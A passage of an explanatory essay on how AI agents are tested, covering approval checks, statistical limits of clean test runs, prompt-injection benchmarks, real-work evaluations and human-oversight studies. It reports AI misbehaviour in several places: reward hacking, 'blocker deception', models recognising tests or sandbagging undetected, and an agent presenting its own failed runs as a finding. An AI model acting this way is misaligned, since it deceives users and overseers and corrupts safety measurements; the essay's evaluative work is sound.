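Finally, testers can measure whether an agent asks before a consequential step. They might list the actions that need approval, such as payments and deletions, and count how often the agent asks first. They should also count unnecessary questions, because an agent that asks about everything will annoy its user and may train them to click "yes" without reading. Shavit and colleagues worry that approval could become a "rubber stamp", especially when a user must approve many actions quickly or lacks the context to understand them. They suggest minimum review times as a possible remedy and leave open how to evaluate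 whether human oversight is effective. A simulated test can show that the agent asked, but testers need a study with people to find out whether users understand and consider what they approve.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent runs without a harmful action. If the true rate of runs with harmful actions is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That probability is 5 percent when p is about 0.0099, so the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 percent. The 95 percent upper limit on the rate after n runs without a harmful action is roughly 3/n.

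Completing 300 test runs without harm is weak assurance for a popular product. An agent that caused harm once in every 1,000 runs would still have a 74 percent chance of passing such a test. If it then handled a million tasks a day, it would take about 1,000 harmful actions daily. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without harm.

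The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and every repetition of a task ends the same way, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is nearly 10 percent. The limit also rises if the grader misses harmful actions. If it catches only half of them, the limit doubles, from 1 percent to about 2 percent for 300 independent runs. In all these cases, the limit applies only to situations like the ones tested.

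Serious events can be very rare. In its first scan for unauthorised access, Anthropic checked roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access and found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 transcripts. A test of 300 such runs would have had less than a 1 percent chance of including an incident.

A developer can deliberately test an agent on hard tasks, which finds faults much faster than a random sample would. OpenAI built one set of safety tests around cases from real use that its existing models were handling badly. It warns that the error rates on these tests do not represent average use. A developer who wants both to find faults and to estimate how often they occur therefore needs a separate sample for each purpose.

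### OpenAI's 2023 guidance

In 2023, when AI agents were new, OpenAI wrote in a white paper on governing them that their evaluation had "more questions than answers". Its central advice was to assess whether an agent can carry out a particular task reliably across the conditions in which people expect to use it. When the stakes are low and reliability matters less, the product should at least make clear to users what to expect.

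Shavit and colleagues assign this testing to the user or to the system deployer, the company that builds a product on top of a model. This is sensible because a hospital or a bank knows much more about its own work than the developer of a general-purpose model does. But a small business may not have the money or skill to test an agent properly. The paper leaves open which tests the model's developer should run on everyone's behalf and how much testing is enough.

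According to the paper, agents are hard to test because errors accumulate over many steps and because testers cannot easily define or anticipate a "long tail" of unusual tasks and events, some of which emerge only when agents deal with people or other agents. This long tail had already slowed the arrival of self-driving cars. Until testing improves, the paper advises deployers and users to rely more on other safeguards, such as human approval for high-stakes actions.

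They also propose testing what damage an agent could cause by mistake or help a malicious user cause. For example, a developer might check whether a model can write personalised propaganda or assist with cyberattacks, and use the result to decide what further safeguards the product needs.

A separate chapter deals with indirect impacts, which arise from the combined use of many agents and society's reaction to it. It covers four:

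- competitors may rush to adopt agents without checking them properly;
- workers may lose their jobs, and some people and firms may benefit much more than others;
- agents may make attacks cheaper relative to defences, or the reverse, for example in cybersecurity;
- many agents may fail at the same time or in the same way.

The chapter proposes no test for any of these four impacts. For simultaneous failures, it recommends "visibility and monitoring" to catch widespread problems as they emerge. For the rest, it calls for public policy, close attention to what is changing and investment in defensive technology. It says that fully addressing all four will probably require strategies beyond those in the paper.

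One of their examples shows how an ordinary success rate can miss the risk of many failures happening at once. A company's loan-approval chatbot fails 1 percent of the time, and a few employees handle the failures. Then a rare fault takes down every copy of the chatbot, and loan approvals stop. The company could have used a test that found the 1 percent failure rate to work out how many staff it needed on a normal day, but the test would not have measured the risk of every copy failing together.

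Part of that risk can be tested in a laboratory. An evaluator could give the same difficult inputs to several companies' agents and count how often they all failed on the same ones. It is harder to find out how many banks will depend on similar agents and whether they will still employ anyone who can approve a loan, and no such test could show either.

### Agent tests in the 2026 system cards

By 2026, developers were publishing agent test results in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Anthropic has largely kept to one set of tests. It tested Claude Opus 5 for malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, for the ability to run influence operations autonomously, and for resistance to prompt injection. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result up to then on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that makes automated attack tools.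 On 1 September, it reported that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, reports mixed results that a single safety score would have hidden. On the two refusal measures, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks (those that could serve either defence or attack) more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. It did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt-injection test, although Anthropic also found it more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

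Anthropic tested how well a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. Because the reduced training removes most refusals, the test measures what the model could do if someone defeated its safeguards. It gives little evidence of how often the released product would take part in such a campaign.

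*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed Anthropic's next card in November. The card again had sections on influence campaigns and prompt injection, and also covered impossible tasks and escapes from test environments.

In OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, the average share of attacks that the model withstood on one set of prompt-injection tests rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent. This cut the failure rate by a factor of about 18.

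An attacker could still improve the odds by trying repeatedly. If each attempt independently had a 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 19 percent chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 98 percent at the older rate. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker who finds a method that works will reuse it. The average also doesn't show whether the remaining failures are scattered at random or come from a few attacks that nearly always succeed.

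OpenAI tested for harmful actions that nobody had requested, and reports that in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do something misaligned and potentially destructive. The company also ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. This test was unusually large, with a 95 percent chance of including at least one instance of a behaviour that occurs once in 18,000 runs. But the ratio doesn't show how many flags either model received, since it would be the same for a fall from 2,000 flags to 1,000 or from four to two.

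OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has a section on "blocker deception". The name suggests an agent that hides whatever stopped it from finishing a task. A grader that checked only for damage would miss this, but a user may act on the false belief that the work is finished.

OpenAI runs its main safety tests on the model without the additional safeguards that protect the finished product, and Anthropic did the same in its agent tests of Opus 5.5. The results may therefore understate how safe the product is. They may also overstate it, because a model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its alignment tests, and adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting. When researchers instructed Astra to underperform, it was able to do so without being detected,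 which is a problem for any method that relies on an agent's scores.

### The case for this kind of testing

The strongest practical reason to test agents in artificial environments is that developers can find problems before anyone gets hurt. An automated test can cover thousands of tasks without using a real bank account. Monitoring a released product shows how people really use it, but users encounter each problem before the developer does. Comparing two versions of a product on live users takes days or weeks, and the company has to deploy a change before it can evaluate it.

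These tests are also easy to repeat. Writing and maintaining the tasks and graders takes work, but a team can rerun the whole set every time it changes the agent. Anthropic says that teams with good tests can adopt a new model within days, while competitors without them face weeks of checking. Without such tests, a developer has no good way to check a report that an agent "feels worse".

Because developers can repeat a test, they can compare two models on identical tasks, tools and graders. Studies of real users cannot control conditions as closely, because users differ and learn from the first model before they try the second. But the comparison is valid only if the test stays the same. OpenAI cautions that scores in its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because policies, graders and tasks change. It has also retired two prompt-injection tests that recent models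 had saturated. Outside benchmarks such as Gray Swan's help because a company cannot quietly redesign a test it does not own.

Anthropic warns in its guide that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match real use, and recommends combining them with monitoring, user feedback, live comparisons and human review. Most of these additions measure how well the product works for its users, through metrics like task completion and continued use, and could miss over-reliance.

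Still, these tests find specific faults that developers can often fix. When a run fails, the transcript usually shows where it went wrong, and developers can permanently add the failed task to the test set. Anthropic used tests this way to improve how its coding agent edits files and to stop it from writing needlessly complicated code. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker to make it more resistant to prompt injection.

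## How well do test scores predict performance in real work?

Test designers choose tasks they can set up, repeat and grade, which may differ from the work employers and clients need done. Researchers can check whether high scores carry over to that work by giving agents some of it and asking people who know it well to judge the results.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help.

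The score was the share of rubric requirements that the output met. The rubric listed what Epoch expects from an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work from an employee. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones, so 65 percent doesn't mean that they are about two-thirds of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget (the limit on how much text a model can produce) so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. An automatic check that the experiment ran and produced a report would have missed this mistake.

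*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, two of them new. None met Epoch's employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. When Epoch's researchers graded the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

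The index had some predictive value. Among models with published results on Epoch's tasks, the two that scored highest on the index in October also led on the hand-graded work. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worse on both. The index seems more useful for separating strong models from weak ones than for ranking two strong models or judging whether either is good enough to use unsupervised.

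There are reasons to interpret the 17 points cautiously. With only 11 tasks, as in October, a 50-point difference on one task would move the average by about 4.5 points. Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered, such as making a basic chart, so the average doesn't estimate how much of its staff's work AI can do. The ranking also depends on the type of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although they found the model poor at software engineering.

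### When people review work that passed, or act as clients

The most direct way to check an automatic grader is to have people review the work it passed. METR did this when estimating GPT-5.4's time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which it is likely to succeed at a given rate. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the automatic scores implied a horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which the model exploited a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Counting only successes without reward hacking lowered the estimate to about six hours.

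METR's reviewers looked for illegitimate successes. A software maintainer deciding whether to accept a change would also care whether the code was readable, followed the project's conventions and would be easy to modify later. Code can pass every test and fail on all of these, so METR's correction probably doesn't account for every change that a maintainer would reject.

The Remote Labor Index evaluates agents' work from a client's point of view, using 240 freelance projects from 358 freelancers, together worth $144,000. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's on the same project, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. When the index launched in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*,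 and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives a later figure of 16.1 percent. Newer models have come out since these figures were published.

Freelance clients sometimes accept work that is worse than the best available, especially if it is cheap, so the index may understate how much agent work they would buy. But its evaluators judge the whole deliverable, as a client would. The sixfold rise suggests that improvements in models carry over to paid work, though the rise began from a very low level.

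### Graders that make mistakes

The effect of grading errors depends on how good the agent is. Suppose an agent does acceptable work on a share s of its tasks. If the grader passes a share a of the acceptable work and a share b of the unacceptable work, the measured score is:

- measured score = s × a + (1 − s) × b

A hypothetical grader passes 95 percent of good work and 20 percent of bad work. An agent that is right half the time would score 57.5 percent, and one that is right 90 percent of the time would score 87.5 percent. The grader's errors raise the weaker agent's score above its true success rate and lower the stronger agent's score below its own, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 30.

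The share of bad work that gets through also depends on the agent, because some agents make more convincing mistakes. If a third agent is also right half the time but gets half of its bad work past the grader, it will score 72.5 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when this isn't what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, based partly on user feedback. But Epoch's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work is another reason to be careful when a model does the grading.

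Nobody has a good estimate of a and b across agent benchmarks. Epoch has begun to review benchmarks individually, and in October it rated one "Verified" and three "Flawed". It could not reach a verdict on four others because their developers had not published enough information. Eight benchmarks are too few to give an overall rate. The four without a verdict are also a problem, because outsiders can't correct a score if they can't inspect how the tester produced it.

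### Tasks that are tidier than real work

A typical benchmark task comes with a clear request and the files needed to complete it. At work, the relevant information may be spread across an old email, a meeting transcript and a colleague's spreadsheet, two of which are out of date. The worker has to find it, work out which version to trust and sometimes decide what the question is.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) built AA-Briefcase to resemble real work more closely. Its tasks come from projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of source files such as Slack threads, emails and data exports. It grades models' work against a rubric and compares their analysis and presentation head to head. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rubric pass rate but met every requirement on only 3 percent of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real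 knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements.

An agent can meet most requirements and still complete very few tasks, because errors accumulate across requirements as they do across the steps of a long task. An agent with an independent 90 percent chance of meeting each of 20 requirements would meet them all only about 12 percent of the time. How useful the work is when it meets 90 percent of the requirements depends on which ones it misses. A client can add a missing chart title in seconds, but a wrong sales figure may make the whole report unreliable.

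Private company code is messy because each company has its own rules for matters such as billing and tax. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports results on code licensed from real companies. Fable 5.1 scored highest, resolving 38.8 percent of its runs. The test covered 640 runs but only ten tasks, so a different ten could easily have given a very different figure.

Research tasks are most clearly defined when someone has already chosen the number to improve. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a harder task, in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as the one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This result comes from a comparison with a single paper, but it fits the pattern in Epoch's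 tests, where models did better on coding and data analysis than on designing informative experiments. Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, likewise found that most recent models did well on structured tasks but varied considerably in their ability to complete whole projects.

### Scores that developers aim at

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This can happen without cheating. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of an agent and releases the one with the best benchmark score. Each score reflects both the version's general ability and quirks that help only on that benchmark, such as formatting answers to suit the grader.

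If ability and quirks vary independently among the versions, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the 20 will score about 5.3 points above the average on the benchmark. Only about half of that advantage will carry over to other work, because choosing the highest score favors ability and quirks equally. Repeating the selection with every new model can widen the gap between benchmark scores and performance on other work, and training directly on similar tasks can widen it much faster.

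One way to check for this is to write new tasks of the same type and keep them private. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers professional tasks from 44 occupations. Its first results came from blind comparisons with experts' work. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the experts' work 47.6 percent of the time. Mercor, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers, has since extended the benchmark with its own private tasks.

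| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Every score may have fallen simply because Mercor's tasks are harder. Difficulty is a less obvious explanation for Fable 5's move from last place among these five models to first. The other four may have become better adapted to the public tasks, or the new tasks may depend more on skills in which Fable 5 is particularly strong. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are inadequate.

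Models' skill at familiar tasks sometimes carries over to new ones. Epoch tested models on *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game from nearly a decade ago that the models knew a lot about, and then on a sequel released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17 percent of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35 percent at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier. Its ability evidently did not come only from what it had read about the original game.

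### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave better to look safe, or it could hide an ability by doing worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 4 percent of the runs it believes are real and never in runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of the test runs, the tester will measure a rate of 2 percent. Running more of the same tests would reduce the random error in that estimate but would not bring it closer to 4 percent.

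Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when high scores might lead developers to block its release or make it unlearn what it knew. The model scored 100 percent on two versions of one task and 99.6 percent on another. But in 52 percent of these samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs that the model recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison condition. The model may have had no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered well because it worked out that the test was about sandbagging. OpenAI treats the scores as reassuring and the signs of recognition as a reason for caution, which seems right.

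This problem is probably growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra. This is evidence about how often the model notices a test. Researchers need a separate comparison to learn how much its behaviour changes when it does.

### What better tests can repair

Private tasks make it harder for developers to optimise for a benchmark, even unintentionally. But they work only while they stay private, and outsiders can't check them for faults, though a trusted auditor could do so without publishing them. Expert grading catches errors that a simple check would miss, such as GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own failed runs, but it is too slow for a test that developers repeat every day. METR's correction of the GPT-5.4 estimate suggests a sensible compromise: software grades everything, and people review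 the apparent successes.

Better tests can also raise a score. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, increasing a model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. Epoch allows only one attempt, without help, which is similarly strict because most employees can ask a question or get comments on a draft. A test of unaided work may therefore underestimate what an agent can do with a competent colleague.

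Testers can also change the test conditions to distinguish between agents with similar scores. Cherep and colleagues describe robotics research in which a very simple controller that did not use its sensors was competitive with trained systems on standard walking benchmarks. When researchers added noise to the sensors, the trained systems did much worse and the simple one kept working. Similarly, a tester could move a file or give an office agent a colleague's outdated note.

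Simulated deployments combine many of these features. In ORGWorld, agents work through simulated nine-hour days, following an organisation's rules without constant direction as their responsibilities change. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20 percent. This separates models much more clearly than the public GDPval tasks, where the five models in the table are within eight points of each other. OpenAI's simulation instead uses real requests from its staff's Codex tasks, which should make the test more representative and perhaps harder for agents to recognise as a test. But a developer can draw such requests only from how people already use its products.

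### What no test of output can repair

Even a test with perfectly realistic tasks and a perfect grader would measure only the agent's work. Whether that work saves time depends on who receives it, even when the score is the same. Suppose a task takes an employee four hours. If she can check the agent's version in one hour and fix it in two, she saves an hour. A less experienced colleague who needs three hours to find the same mistakes and two to fix them loses an hour. Someone who doesn't check the work saves the most time but passes the mistakes on.

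OpenAI's researchers found that models could complete GDPval tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts. But, as Axios noted, those figures covered only the model's running time and fees, not the human effort needed to use it in a real workplace. Measuring that effort requires trials with workers.

Epoch now partly automates its basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. A test can confirm that the charts are acceptable, but someone would have to study the staff to find out whether they still notice the occasional bad chart, or whether new employees learn less about the data when they no longer plot it themselves.

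Hong and colleagues suggest that AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark scores because work that meets 65 percent of the requirements still needs a person to correct it. They expect more impact as models meet all the requirements on more tasks. This is plausible, but impact could also be slow because managers don't trust agents or because companies have not reorganised around them. Tests of output can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't involve managers or companies. The Remote Labor Index also can't be used to predict what will happen to freelancers. If clients gave agents the 16 percent of projects that Fable 5 did well enough, freelancers might lose about a sixth of their commissions. They might lose more if prices fell, or less if lower prices led clients to order more work.

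## What do studies with human participants show about agents?

An agent that makes more mistakes can still be safer if its users catch more of them. In an invented example, two shopping agents ask for approval before they buy anything. 5 percent of Agent A's proposals are wrong, and users approve 60 percent of those, so 3 percent of its proposals end in a wrong purchase. Agent B is wrong in 8 percent of its proposals but explains its choices better. Its users approve only 20 percent of the wrong ones, so 1.6 percent of its proposals end in a wrong purchase.

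Only a study with people could measure the 60 and 20 percent of mistakes that users approve. Agent B does better only if its users approve fewer than 37.5 percent of its mistakes. The tester should also count the good purchases that users reject. If agent B's users rejected one correct proposal in ten, then in every 1,000 proposals they would reject 64 bad purchases and 92 good ones.

### Do people catch an agent's mistakes?

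In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent to do them with. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks because of a defect in two others, and passed the checks despite a silent defect in the remaining two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

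One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could find this bug by entering a charge and an equal refund and seeing that the balance wasn't zero.

Participants readily spotted the defects that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39 percent) that the checks didn't catch. They missed about as many as agent A's imaginary users did. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

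Most of them had tried to check the code:

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. Experience with AI agents made no difference to the results, but skill in Python did. Python beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, while advanced programmers fixed 57 percent.

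The 39 percent figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rate ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. The rate for ordinary work could also be higher or lower. Four of the six tasks contained a defect, which may have made participants suspicious, and they did much better in the second half, after seeing their results from the first. On the other hand, one participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would have done more checking on more serious work.

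The order of the tasks may have mattered too. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the effect is real, people may check less as an agent becomes more reliable. Suppose agent B's developer cut its error rate from 8 to 4 percent, and users responded by approving 40 percent of its mistakes instead of 20. The share of wrong purchases would still be 1.6 percent, even though the capability score had improved a lot.

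Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this is a general problem. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, which observed that automation takes away the practice operators need to step in when it fails. They expect users of agents to suffer from "approval fatigue" and to lose the skills needed to check the agents' work. Their position paper draws on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation. A laboratory session of an hour or two can show that people miss errors, but it is too short to show whether they are getting worse at finding them.

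### Do better explanations help?

Agent B's advantage came from its explanations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, to test whether explanations provide such an advantage. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser and lists its steps alongside screenshots.

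In the first study, employees of a large technology company used the unmodified system. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and the person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In another task, a participant read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

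The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary based on the task's specification. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's approach was reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price, so describing the plan may reassure users without helping them find errors.

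For the third study, the researchers built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were also more confident than before, by 0.85 standard deviations. With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate gain in accuracy, but its results are a good reason not to assume that clearer explanations will reduce approval of mistakes to 20 percent.

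*Sidekick* (2026) reports a better result from a study with 30 participants. Its system signals an agent's progress in the background, summarises the agent's work when the user returns, and speaks and displays the agent's reasoning while the user is watching. Participants multitasked better with it than with text updates, and it helped them trace the agent's errors and actions. These results are compatible, because an error is easier to trace once you suspect there is one.

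An explanation can also persuade the user to make a mistake. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments on harmful manipulation offer a method for studying this. They measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much those tactics change people's beliefs and actions. A tester could count how often a shopping agent invents a deadline, then compare how many wrong purchases people approve with and without the false deadline.

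The tester needs to know both how often an agent uses a tactic and how much the tactic raises wrong approvals. An agent that used the tactic in 10 percent of conversations, and raised wrong approvals by 2 percentage points in those conversations, would raise the overall rate by 0.2 points. An agent that used it in only 1 percent of conversations, but raised wrong approvals by 30 points in them, would raise the overall rate by 0.3 points. A tester who only counted tactics would rank the first agent as worse, although the second causes more wrong approvals.

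### Does an agent save its users time?

The best-known experiment is a randomised trial by METR, an independent evaluator. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. Together, the developers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each task. When developers could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor that includes an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

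Developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had reduced it by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39 percent reduction, and those in machine learning had predicted 38 percent.

Developers listed their tasks before the tasks were assigned, which was important because it let Becker and colleagues measure the time to finish work already chosen. Some earlier experiments had instead counted lines of code or completed changes, but AI can raise these counts without anyone getting more done, for instance by writing longer code.

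The trial studied experienced developers on large projects they knew well, using tools that are now far out of date, so it provides little evidence of how much today's agents help. Its more lasting result is the gap of 39 percentage points between what developers believed and what the researchers measured.

In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

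Developers' reluctance to work without AI caused problems for the study. Some refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide the time AI saves. If a developer has nine tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest, it would save 1.5 of the nine hours, or 17 percent. If the developer kept those three tasks out of the trial, the trial would show no saving.

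In the post *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes already holding back important or daunting tasks in the first trial, and warns that people citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the tasks and developers missing from the second experiment. It estimated a speedup of about 20 percent, using assumptions chosen to favour large gains.

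Surveys can study AI's effects without taking anyone's tools away. In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of how much it raised the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have covered.

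Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people gave at least two estimates of tenfold or more, and in the two cases where METR could look at public work, it was confident that the person had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

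I would not use any of these numbers to predict how much time a current agent will save.

 Taken together, though, they are a warning against accepting either a benchmark score or a user's own impression as a measure of time saved.

### What usage records show

Passive monitoring covers far more people than any experiment. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with its public API, which other developers use to access its models.

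New users of Claude Code let the agent run without approving its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 percent. They also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong.

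That is plausible, but the records fit other explanations too. Claude Code asks for approval by default, and Anthropic notes that part of the rise may come from people changing the settings to suit preferences they already had. The people who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. For example, 20 of 100 new users might approve everything automatically while the other 80 never do. If all 20 kept using the agent but only 28 of the 80 did, the share of users who approve everything automatically would rise from 20 to 42 percent without anyone changing their behaviour.

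Anthropic could test some of these explanations with an experiment that randomly assigns different default settings to new users. Collecting more monitoring records would not help much, even on the scale of a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people.

Records also contain little information about how carefully people check. In the Python experiment, participants who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 62 percent of the task not typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed it. They were probably reading and thinking, but a usage log might not distinguish that from taking a break. Eye tracking and heart-rate data didn't reliably separate the two groups either. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. Whether people should give them more depends partly on how many mistakes people would then miss, which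 approval records don't measure.

Reading conversations can reveal more than counting clicks. In *Interaction Readiness*, Venkatesh (2026) scored 50 conversations between university students and a chatbot tutor used in a 2024 course on artificial intelligence. In one, a student who had to write a personal response to a film gave the tutor a few notes and asked it to turn them into a finished answer, which it did. Venkatesh counts this as a failure of tutoring, although a test of accuracy or task completion would probably pass it. The tutor's most common fault was doing more than its role should allow.

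In the study that collected the conversations, students who used AI to avoid the work an assignment was meant to make them do tended to do worse in exams, but the transcripts aren't enough to tell whether the tutor was the cause.

### Can simulated users replace people?

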